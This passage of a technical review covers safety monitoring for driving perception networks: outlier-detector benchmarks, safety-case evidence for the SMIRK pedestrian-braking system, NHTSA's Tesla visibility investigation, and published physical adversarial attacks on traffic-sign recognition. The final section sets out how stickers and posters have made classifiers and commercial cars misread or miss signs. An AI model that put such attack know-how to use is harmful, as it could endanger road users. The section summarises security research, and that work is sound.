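With Tiny ImageNet as the source of outliers, a detector with an AUROC of 87% still raised false alarms on about half of the familiar images. This is partly because some classes occur in both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Some of the "outliers" therefore show familiar objects, and no detector could separate the two sets completely.

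The near-linear link with accuracy also appeared only on Tiny ImageNet. With house numbers, higher accuracy raised the worst results but did not reliably raise the others, and the noise results showed no clear pattern.

The detectors' AUROC also varied by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers among network versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Poor settings may explain part of this for ODIN and OpenMax, because the team tuned each detector only once per network. But the baseline's results varied too, and it has no settings to tune. Developers who retrain a network therefore have to test its detector again, even if the network's accuracy has hardly changed.

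VGG16 did worst on noise. With ODIN its AUROC was 5.5%, so ODIN nearly always scored noise as more familiar than real photographs. Henriksson and colleagues explain that the noise stimulated the network more strongly than the training images did. The two-class example in the previous section has the same weakness, since an extreme feature value produced the highest confidence.

ODIN had the highest AUROC in six of the twelve combinations of network and outlier set, the baseline in five and OpenMax in one. On Wide ResNet 28, ODIN's AUROC was 99.8% for noise but only 83.5% for house numbers. A developer who tests a detector on one kind of outlier therefore learns little about how it will handle another.

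### Choosing a threshold in advance

AUROC covers all possible thresholds, but engineers have to choose one before they know which outliers the vehicle will meet. Ferreira and colleagues tested detectors under this restriction by setting their parameters using only familiar images. They attached ODIN, outside-of-the-box and a reconstruction method called ALOOC to LeNet, a small convolutional classifier. Their 79 test sets covered new classes, adversarial images, noise, severe sensor failures and changed conditions such as snow.

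The detectors were scored with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for random guessing and −1 for a detector that is always wrong. Overall, the detectors did about as well as guessing, and none was significantly better than the others. When Belgian traffic signs were the outliers among German ones, the coefficients ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. ODIN flagged all the Belgian signs but also 99% of the German ones. ALOOC scored 0.81 on German signs in heavy snow but −0.28 in heavy fog.

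The detectors also worsened results on familiar images, because each alarm cancelled the classifier's answer. On German signs, the coefficient was 0.96 for the classifier alone and 0.50 to 0.64 with a detector.

Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that setting the thresholds another way would have changed their results. A version of ODIN that rejects nearly every familiar sign probably just has a bad threshold, and LeNet is much smaller than the networks Henriksson's team used. But a developer still has to find a good threshold. In their larger study, Henriksson and colleagues chose the settings with the best average AUROC, which they could calculate only because they had outliers to test on. That advantage and the use of a metric that needs no fixed threshold probably explain much of the difference between the two teams' results.

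### Unfamiliar images or wrong answers?

Suppose a detector raises an alarm on a snow-covered sign that the classifier classifies correctly. The alarm is correct if the detector is meant to find unfamiliar images, but false if it is meant to catch the classifier's errors. For an ordinary, clearly visible sign that the classifier misclassifies, an alarm would be false under the first task and correct under the second.

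In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should judge detectors by the network errors they catch, since not every unfamiliar image is dangerous and some familiar ones are. They still recommend testing on each kind of unfamiliar image, because a detector may catch more errors in fog than in snow.

It can also make sense to flag unfamiliar images that the network gets right, because a correct answer may be luck and developers have test evidence only for the conditions they sampled. The Chinese sign in the example from Hodge and colleagues lies outside the operational design domain, so it should set off an alarm even if the network reads it correctly.

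The two aims are the same for objects that belong to none of the network's classes, like those in ImageNet-O. The 2024 survey gives the example of a dog crossing the road when the network was trained on Cityscapes, which has no class for dogs.

A detector can be good at flagging misclassified images and poor at flagging outliers, or the reverse. Pohland and Tomlin tested detectors on both tasks, using German speed-limit signs, with 20 km/h signs as the outliers, and photographs of a park, with images of the area around a pavilion as the outliers. Their own method, PaRCE, combines the classifier's confidence with reconstruction error. The table gives AUROC for separating correctly classified images from misclassified ones and from outliers.

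| Method | Signs: errors | Signs: outliers | Park: errors | Park: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 97% | 94% | 67% | 69% |
| Confidence with temperature | 97% | 94% | 87% | 56% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 74% | 83% | 54% | 97% |
| PaRCE | 97% | 94% | 58% | 98% |

Plain output confidence was enough for the road signs. In the park, k-nearest neighbours found the outliers almost perfectly but was hardly better than chance at finding errors. PaRCE performed similarly there, although its score is meant to estimate the probability that the classifier is right.

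Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose judging a detector by what happens to the vehicle. They define three quantities, each averaged over the test images:

- Safety gain = safety with the detector − safety of the network alone
- Residual hazard = safety with a perfect network − safety with the detector
- Availability cost = mission progress with the network alone − mission progress with the detector

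The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of using the network alone. Developers have to state how they score safety and progress, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

If safety means only catching wrong labels, the three quantities reduce to ordinary error counts. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness, a detector based on the classifier's own features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It caught about 23% of the wrong answers and cancelled about 23% of the correct ones, no better than raising alarms at random. A detector based on an autoencoder caught 57% of the wrong answers but cancelled 45% of the correct ones.

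Guerin and colleagues then simulated a drive in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A pedestrian-detection network controlled the emergency brake. A monitor checked the image contrast and whether the network's boxes were consistent from frame to frame, and it stopped the car when either check failed. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare, and scored the monitor in two ways.

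| What counts as safety | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching network errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Preventing collisions | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and rarely raised a false alarm. But it prevented only half of the collisions and cut the car's driving time by 80%. The simulated car stopped instantly at each alarm and stayed stopped for the rest of the run, so a single false alarm lost all the remaining frames. A car that could slow down and then continue would lose less time, but the size of the loss in this test could not be predicted from the frame-level score.

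False alarms can also be dangerous. In another of the team's tests, a drone that had lost its position chose an emergency landing site from camera images. If the monitor rejected every site, the drone stopped its motors and came down by parachute wherever it was, so rejecting a safe site could make the landing more dangerous. The safety gain was 0.805 when the team scored the monitor only on whether it rejected unsafe sites, but 0.108 when they compared the sites actually chosen.

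### Outlier detectors in a safety case

In their first study, Henriksson and colleagues argued that developers who follow ISO 21448 should make an outlier detector a safety requirement. They added that such detectors were not yet well enough understood for the vehicle's final safety checks. The 2025 review by Hodge and colleagues at the University of York describes how a detector can fit into a safety case.

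They want developers to start by setting a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Engineers can't test against a demand for "a robust OOD detector" (OOD stands for out-of-distribution). Developers also have to decide what an alarm triggers, such as a request for human help or a safe fallback, and design the vehicle to respond in time. These decisions belong together because, as the simulated braking test shows, the acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what each alarm makes the car do.

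The review distinguishes filters, which use the perception network itself to detect outliers, from wrappers, which are separate models placed around it. Filters need little extra computing, but Henriksson's experiments showed that their quality depends on the network. A wrapper provides a more independent check, but developers must build and verify a second model. ALOOC, for instance, took up 98.9 MB in Ferreira's benchmark, compared with 3.8 MB for the classifier it monitored.

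A detector that only looks for unfamiliar images may miss some errors. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign that was in the training data but that the network failed to learn because of how engineers set up the training. Such a detector would not flag the sign as unfamiliar, so developers need another way to find the error, such as testing each class separately.

The York review also cites an experiment by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues with 20 detection methods, in which errors in the training labels clearly reduced detection performance. Many of the methods could not distinguish outliers from familiar images that the classifier had misclassified.

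### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

A US investigation of Tesla concerns a detector already in use on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, relaying a Reuters report, Tesla introduced a system to detect degraded visibility when it dropped radar and began relying on cameras alone.

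The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles on October 17, 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes the problem broadly as a failure "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions".

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA closed that evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek. The new opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It describes the problem more specifically, as a failure of the degradation detector "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

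On July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation was apparently still open in early December 2026, and NHTSA had not announced a recall.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla FSD involves nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, and an update by Tesla might have prevented three of them. Briefly's *Teslas full self driving is on the cusp of a recall* quotes NHTSA's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Electrek lists sun glare and fog among these conditions.

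A late alarm can count as a success in a test on single images and still be useless on the road. At 44 mph a car covers about 20 metres a second and, with the braking limits from the Tempe case, needs roughly 41 metres to stop. If the alarm comes one second before impact, the car cannot stop in time even if the driver brakes at once. In its letter, NHTSA asks whether the system alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond". AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection do not measure whether an alarm comes early enough.

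The nine crashes cannot show how often Tesla's detector fails, because NHTSA selected cases that ended in a collision. Calculating that rate would also require the number of times the system warned drivers early enough. To judge whether Tesla could make the detector more sensitive, NHTSA would need to know how many false alarms drivers already get.

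## SMIRK: a safety case for a pedestrian detector

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for a simulated car. Its developers published the code, the images and the whole safety case, so outsiders can follow its assessment from the first hazard analysis to the final conclusion. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the two-year project, in which the Swedish research institute RISE worked with several companies. A radar detects objects ahead of the car, a convolutional network decides whether the object is a pedestrian, and an outlier detector can override the network, in which case the car does not brake.

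SMIRK exists only inside ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. On the project's web page, RISE forbids the use of SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### ISO 21448 and AMLAS

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken down. For example, a camera network may run as designed and still fail to detect a person. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, but not deliberate attacks.

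Developers who follow the standard first specify the function and ask what harm it could cause. If a risk is too high, they look for the conditions that trigger it and change the design. They then verify the design against the hazardous scenarios they already know. During validation, they search for scenarios they have not thought of, and they must show that the vehicle is unlikely enough to encounter one. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from the standard, in which a detector ignores a person on a skateboard because the person moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data.

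ISO 21448 does not specify what evidence is enough for a learned component, so the SMIRK team used AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the assurance work into six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument, and the six arguments together form the component's safety case.

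| Stage | Task | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements of the system apply to the learned component | Assigned it two hazards, missed pedestrians and needless braking |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for the network | Wrote six performance and four robustness requirements |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the images | Generated images from 5,028 simulated scenes |
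| 4. Learning | Train the network and test it on held-back images | Trained it on three of eight human figures |
| 5. Verification | Test it independently on images its developers have not used | Had another company's engineers test it on 208,884 images |
| 6. Deployment | Build it into the system and test the whole | Ran 38 scenarios in the simulator |

AMLAS covers only the learned component, so others have to supply the safety requirements for the whole system, including how much risk is acceptable. The SMIRK team assumed, without showing it, that the rest of the car's development complied with ISO 26262, the standard for faults and malfunctions. A newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles, and BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies it to an object detector.

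### From one sentence to numeric limits

SMIRK's top-level requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team kept the operational design domain very simple. It covers a single-lane country road through green fields, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The pedestrian is upright, so someone who has fallen on the road is outside the domain.

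At a hazard workshop, the team identified two ways SMIRK could violate the requirement. It could miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, but the team rated this hazard as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. It could also brake when it should not, which the team calls ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver cannot prevent it. The rating for missed pedestrians seems generous, since drivers need emergency braking mainly when they have failed to react.

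The team then split the sentence in two. For the "if" part, the component must identify the pedestrian whenever the radar data predict a collision in less than four seconds. For the "only if" part, it must reject input that does not resemble the training data. Rejecting such input is only a rough substitute for avoiding ghost braking. The car should not brake hard for a litter bin shaped like a person, though the bin may resemble the training data, and it should brake for a pedestrian in unusual clothes, who may not.

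The four-second threshold defines "imminent". The team took it from PeVi, an earlier pedestrian-detection system, and checked it against braking distances. At 70 km/h a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, close to the 80 metres used in several of SMIRK's numeric limits.

The SMIRK team adapted many of those limits from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which set out requirements for a self-driving car approaching a crossing in the UK.

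| Requirement for the component | Limit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | An example in AMLAS |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | The team's earlier work on outlier detectors |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | The team's earlier work on outlier detectors |
| Sequences of five frames with more than one miss | at most 1% | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
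| Error in the pedestrian's position | at most 50 cm | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Images processed per second | at least 10 | The effect of reaction time on braking distance |

Gauerhof and colleagues estimate that a car at 60 km/h needs about 50 metres to stop comfortably, so the network must be reliable at that distance. They allow it to miss a pedestrian in one frame out of five because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. They judge that a position error of 50 cm leaves enough of a safety margin.

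These reasons are rough and apply to a particular car. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows the car by 20 km/h each second, which would stop it in 25 metres, so the other 25 metres must cover delays or serve as a margin. Their camera takes 30 frames a second, so five frames last a sixth of a second, but at SMIRK's ten frames a second they last half a second.

The 93% has no such justification. It appears in an AMLAS example about identifying people in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". Hawkins and colleagues do not derive the number, and they say the examples in their guide are only for clarification. The paper by Gauerhof and colleagues does not contain the number.

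Borg and colleagues write that they validated the 93% figure for SMIRK empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests. But the network in those tests performed much better than 93%, so its success does not show that a network at 93% would be safe enough. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) argues that in aviation the safety assessment of the system should come first and shape the metrics for the network.

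### The pedestrian detector and the autoencoder

When the radar data predict a collision within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to its pedestrian detector, YOLOv5s. If YOLOv5s finds a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Hand-written rules then test whether the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

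YOLO ("you only look once") detectors divide the image into a grid and predict boxes for all the cells in a single pass, with a confidence and a class for each box. They then remove duplicate boxes. YOLOv5s is a small version with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights. The team trained it from scratch for ten passes through the training images, with "pedestrian" as the only class. They set the confidence threshold at 0.448, which gave 0.1% false positives per image on the validation set.

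The autoencoder compresses the image of the detected object to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original amount, and then rebuilds it. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. For example, if three pixels have brightness values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder rebuilds them as 0.25, 0.45 and 0.85, each is off by 0.05 and the score is 0.0025. SMIRK would accept this object because the score is below its threshold of 0.004. If each pixel were off by 0.1, the score would be 0.01 and SMIRK would reject the object.

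The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This was promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cube on the road filled too little of the image to change the score much. They then tried three ways of cutting out the detected object, and stretching the contents of its bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best.

At close range, the autoencoder still could not reliably tell pedestrians from cylinders. Borg and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of close-up training images. They switched off the outlier check for objects less than 10 metres away. If SMIRK rejects a more distant object even once, it treats that object as an outlier for the rest of the encounter, so one false rejection can stop the car from braking for a pedestrian at all.

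### Verification on 208,884 images

The team generated all the images from a stationary simulated car. Eight human figures each crossed the road or walked along it in 616 combinations of speed, direction and position. Five basic shapes each crossed it in 20 ways. Because the figures vary so little from scene to scene, the team gave each data set its own figures:

| Data set | Figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
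| Development | Man in casual clothes, businessman, woman in business casual clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Engineers from Infotiv, a company that had no part in developing the network, led the verification. These are their results for YOLOv5s alone and with the outlier detector:

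| Measure | Limit | YOLOv5s alone | With outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with more than one miss | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

YOLOv5s on its own exceeded the limit for false positives. Adding the outlier detector brought them well below the limit, but misses within 50 metres rose almost 18-fold. The largest position error was 12.8 cm. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements.

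That conclusion depends on which version of the five-frame limit applies. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, but the results table uses 3%. The component with its outlier detector has more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets only the 3% limit.

The sequences also show that the misses come in runs. With the outlier detector, the component missed about 2% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were scattered at random, only about 0.4% of sequences would contain more than one miss. Runs of misses are especially harmful in SMIRK because a later frame may not correct an earlier error.

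A smaller inconsistency is that one table gives 2,927 misses within 50 metres and another gives 2,972. The first is correct, because the images show a pedestrian within 50 metres 87,012 times and the component found 84,085 of them, which leaves 2,927. The same subtraction for 80 metres gives 2,972, so someone probably copied that number into the wrong row. Both round to 3.2%.

The 93% limit is also hard to interpret, because the team divided the number of pedestrians found by the number of images, including those with no pedestrian. Even a perfect network would have scored only 96.3%. Of the images that show a pedestrian within 80 metres, the component with its outlier detector got 98.0% right.

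The same kind of average makes YOLOv5s look much better on false positives than it was. Going by the published totals, only 708 of the 158,066 images within 80 metres contain a basic shape. YOLOv5s alone produced about 306 false positives on them, or 43 per 100 images. The overall rate was 0.21% only because cubes and pyramids were rare in the test. If they had appeared in a tenth of the images, the rate would have been above 4%.

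The simulated world probably explains why YOLOv5s mistook so many shapes for people. Almost every object in its training images was a person, and the only others were cylinders, which appeared in 0.23% of the images. Borg and colleagues found that even these few cylinders were essential for teaching the network to distinguish pedestrians from shapes. Real street images would also contain trees, signs, bins and parked cars.

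The outlier detector rejected every cube and pyramid. The 23 false positives that remained within 80 metres were all pedestrians whose boxes had an intersection over union below the team's threshold of 0.5, and none was a case of ghost braking as the team defined it. In one of the paper's examples, little more than a pedestrian's arm is visible and the ratio is 0.3. This counts as a false positive in the component test, although braking would have been right if the pedestrian was on a collision course.

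### Results by data slice

The team also scored the detector on slices, which are subsets of the verification images that share a property such as the pedestrian's distance or type. The table gives the number of missed pedestrians in most of these slices.

| Slice | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by YOLOv5s alone | Missed with outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 165 | 2,927 |
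| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 45 | 45 |
| Touching the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |
| Male | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Female | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The outlier detector added 2,762 misses across the whole set, all of them pedestrians within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to recover from an error. Closer pedestrians show more detail, which may be harder for the autoencoder to rebuild. The lack of close-up training images that caused problems within 10 metres may also have had an effect beyond that distance.

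The male slice accounts for 2,546 (92%) of the added misses. But each of the last three slices contains only one figure, and the male one is the construction worker, so this is poor evidence that the detector works worse for men in general, especially as two of the three figures in the training data were men. The construction worker's clothing is a more likely cause, since the training figures wore only casual or business clothes.

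The construction worker also appears to break the 7% limit. The three figures walked through the same scenes, so each should account for about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres. With 2,546 added misses, the component failed to identify the construction worker in nearly 9% of those images. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, which they call the most troublesome slice, and found that the component met them. They report no such check for the construction worker, although one of their robustness requirements is that the component identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

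SMIRK's two network requirements conflict here. The construction worker was unfamiliar, so the outlier detector met the second requirement by rejecting him. But YOLOv5s had already met the first by identifying him correctly in almost every image, and the rejection turned correct answers into misses.

The outlier detector added only 21 misses in the internal test, so the problem became apparent only in testing with new figures. Three figures are far too few to estimate how many real pedestrians the outlier detector would reject.

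About 93% of the misses for children occurred beyond 80 metres, where a child fills only a few pixels, so these misses are less serious than they look. Pedestrians at the edge of the image are a greater concern, and the component with the outlier detector missed 22% of them. They are the only partly hidden pedestrians in the test, since the scenes contain no parked cars or other objects that could hide someone.

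### Thirty-eight scenarios in the simulator

For the system-level test, the team put the component into a moving simulated car and let it control the brakes. In 25 scenarios, the car would hit a pedestrian unless it braked. In the other 13, a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid was on a collision course, and SMIRK was not supposed to brake.

SMIRK avoided 23 of the 25 collisions with pedestrians and did not brake for any of the shapes. The team also repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in every numerical value and reports that all these runs passed. The component took at most 51.6 milliseconds per image, about half the time allowed.

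In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK started to brake as soon as the radar data indicated a collision less than four seconds away, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres from the car, and braking reduced the speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second.

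The second collision is puzzling because the car slowed by only 0.01 metres per second. At a combined speed of about 19 metres per second, it had roughly one second before impact, and full braking should have slowed it far more. The radar component may have reported the danger late, which the recorded delay of zero would not show because it is measured from that report. Borg and colleagues write only that SMIRK barely reduced the speed.

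The team chose the scenarios by pairwise testing. Six parameters, including the pedestrian's appearance, speed and direction, gave 2,430 possible combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from two different parameters occurs in at least one scenario. Borg and colleagues state that their 25 scenarios achieve this, but at least 30 would be needed to pair each of the six appearances with each of the five directions. The construction worker, for example, never stands still and never starts in the middle of the road. Similarly, none of the shapes stands still or starts on the road, although the plan includes both, so the test has no equivalent of a traffic cone in the car's lane.

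The scenarios also test the "only if" condition in just one way. A pedestrian who walks beside the road, or who will be out of the car's path in time, should not trigger the brakes, but no scenario includes such a pedestrian. SMIRK tends to brake early. In 19 of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, the car stayed at least 16 metres from the pedestrian. On a real road, many people would have moved out of the way within the four seconds, and braking fully for them would be a form of ghost braking.

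The driving test was also too small to reveal the problem with the construction worker, who appears in four of the scenarios. If the outlier detector wrongly rejected him in 9% of encounters, it would still accept him in all four scenarios about 69% of the time, and in all eight runs, including the altered repeats, about 47% of the time.

### The strength of the safety case

Borg and colleagues argue that they have enough evidence that the network in SMIRK is safe within its operational design domain. Their evidence on ghost braking comes from a few plain geometric shapes. A cube is easy to reject because it looks nothing like a person. On a real road, objects that look like people, such as statues or life-size advertisements, would be the most likely to cause ghost braking. An autoencoder might rebuild these as well as it rebuilds pedestrians. If engineers lowered the threshold to catch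 them, SMIRK would also reject more people in unfamiliar clothes.

The verification images were also less demanding than AMLAS recommends. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to test a network "to breaking point", with realistic but difficult combinations of conditions. SMIRK's verification set has new figures and shapes, but the same road, light and range of movements as the training set. This is partly because the operational design domain is narrow and permits hardly any difficult conditions.

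Gauerhof and colleagues checked their requirements against real images from JAAD, a public collection of street videos. JAAD failed many of the requirements. It contained no crossings filmed in the UK and no fog, and most pedestrians were too close to the camera. A convolutional detector they trained on the videos missed 29% of pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels, averaged over a range of false-positive rates. These figures are not directly comparable with SMIRK's, because the networks, images and metrics differ. But the SMIRK team could generate images to match its data requirements, which developers who work with real footage cannot do.

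Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits. They write that simulator images particularly restrict the variety of non-pedestrian objects. All the basic shapes shared one simple radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests. In earlier work, some of the team had found that very similar scenarios can turn out quite differently in two simulators. The team did not study how the safety case would carry over to a real car, or to one with several assistance systems. They expect that for a real car, the evidence about data and deployment would have to change the most.

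The team also reports a problem with publishing any safety case. Its industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in any way that might suggest liability, so the team removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what. It accepts that this weakens the validity of the work.

Socha, Borg and Henriksson (2022) offer SMIRK to other researchers as a basis for work on testing and requirements. Gu and colleagues have since extended its image data set, which they consider not representative enough of inner-city crossings because it never shows more than one pedestrian. They added scenes with several people and built a catalogue of 104 crossing patterns, which they used to find and classify crossings in real street videos. They did not retest SMIRK's braking.

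## Altered traffic signs in the laboratory and in commercial cars

A safety case like SMIRK's does not cover changes to the road scene meant to mislead the network, because ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks. Traffic signs are an obvious target because they stand in public places and cars are supposed to obey them. In a hiding attack, someone alters a real sign so that the car fails to recognise it. In an appearing attack, someone puts up an object that the car mistakes for a sign but people do not.

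### Why small changes can flip an answer

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs only a linear score. Such a score multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, as a convolutional filter does. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative one "speed limit". Now someone changes every pixel by 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the score. Each pixel contributes only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but together they lower the score by

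10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

An image that started with a score of 2, or an 88% probability of a stop sign, ends up with a score of −3, or 5%. No pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of the brightness range, so a person would hardly notice the difference.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, the score typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05, a hundredth as much. A network can therefore cope well with camera noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues found that, after ordinary training, a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images. Adding random noise to the training images barely changed the error rate (86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise), while training on adversarial images cut it to 17.9%.

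A sticker changes fewer pixels but changes each one more. In the same example, a sticker that covers 240 pixels and shifts each by 0.5 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 240 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 6.

Real networks are not linear, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined were more non-linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear explanation. The sum shows how tiny changes can combine, but it does not fully explain the errors of deep networks. The sum also shows why testing an image with random changes gives weak evidence of local robustness, which only a proof can establish.

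### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker who alters a real sign cannot control individual pixels, because the camera's distance and angle keep changing. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested whether altered signs could still mislead a network. They built two convolutional classifiers, one for US signs (91% accurate on its test set) and one for German signs with US stop signs added (95.7%). They designed the alterations with full access to both networks. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier output the speed limit they had chosen.

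| Classifier and alteration to the stop sign | Success in stationary photographs | Success in video from a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| US signs, printed poster | 100% | 100% |
| US signs, black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs, stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

Each rate from the stationary tests is based on only 15 combinations of distance and angle, all within 40 feet (12 metres) of the sign. For the videos, the team drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

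The car in this experiment carried only a smartphone camera, and no network controlled it. The team also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. When the crops were partly random, the stickers made the US classifier give a wrong label in 90% of cases and the chosen label in 70%. For the German classifier, the figures were 100% and 60%.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that a network is useless in a car if someone has to crop the sign first. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker study's pictures and videos, and both detected the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are imprecise, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. Lu and colleagues suspected that this disrupts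 the attack. They also noted that the sticker study had shrunk each sign to 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker might need to change fewer pixels.

Lu and colleagues published no detection rates, and their result applies only to signs designed to mislead classifiers. Later attacks target detectors directly. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested one outdoors in *AdROD*, and a YOLO detector failed on the altered stop sign in every frame taken between 8 and 4 metres away.

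### Four commercial cars

Commercial cars use networks that outsiders cannot inspect, and other software processes the network's output before the driver sees a result. At the 2025 NDSS computer-security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues presented what they describe as the first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on such cars. They tested four car models and estimate that their setup covers at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. To avoid identifying the four models, they published a list of five that includes one they did not test.

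The team altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs using three attack methods from earlier research, including the one from the sticker study. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they used signs designed to fool two research detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. All tests took place outdoors on sunny afternoons, in similar light.

Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car. But success on one car model or type of sign did not mean success on others, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had reported for research networks. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss the attacks as a laboratory effect, but it also cannot tell from the laboratory rates how often an attack would work on its cars.

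One likely reason is that an altered sign designed against one network often fails on another. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested eight detectors against an appearing attack from earlier research. The attack succeeded in 98.6% of cases on YOLO v3, the network its designers had used, but its success rate averaged only about 5% on the other seven.

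Wang and colleagues identify another potential cause in the cars' software, which they call spatial memorization. Once the software has recognised a sign, it treats the sign as present until the car no longer needs to react to it, for example because the car has passed the sign's position. This is useful even without attackers, because a passing truck can block the camera's view of a stop sign that the car has already recognised.

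### Why memory makes hiding hard and false signs easy

Suppose the camera takes 20 frames of a sign as the car approaches, and one recognition is enough for the car to store it. Suppose also that an attack works in each frame independently with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attack has to work in all 20 frames, which has probability p^20. To make the car store a false sign, it has to work in at least one frame, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^20.

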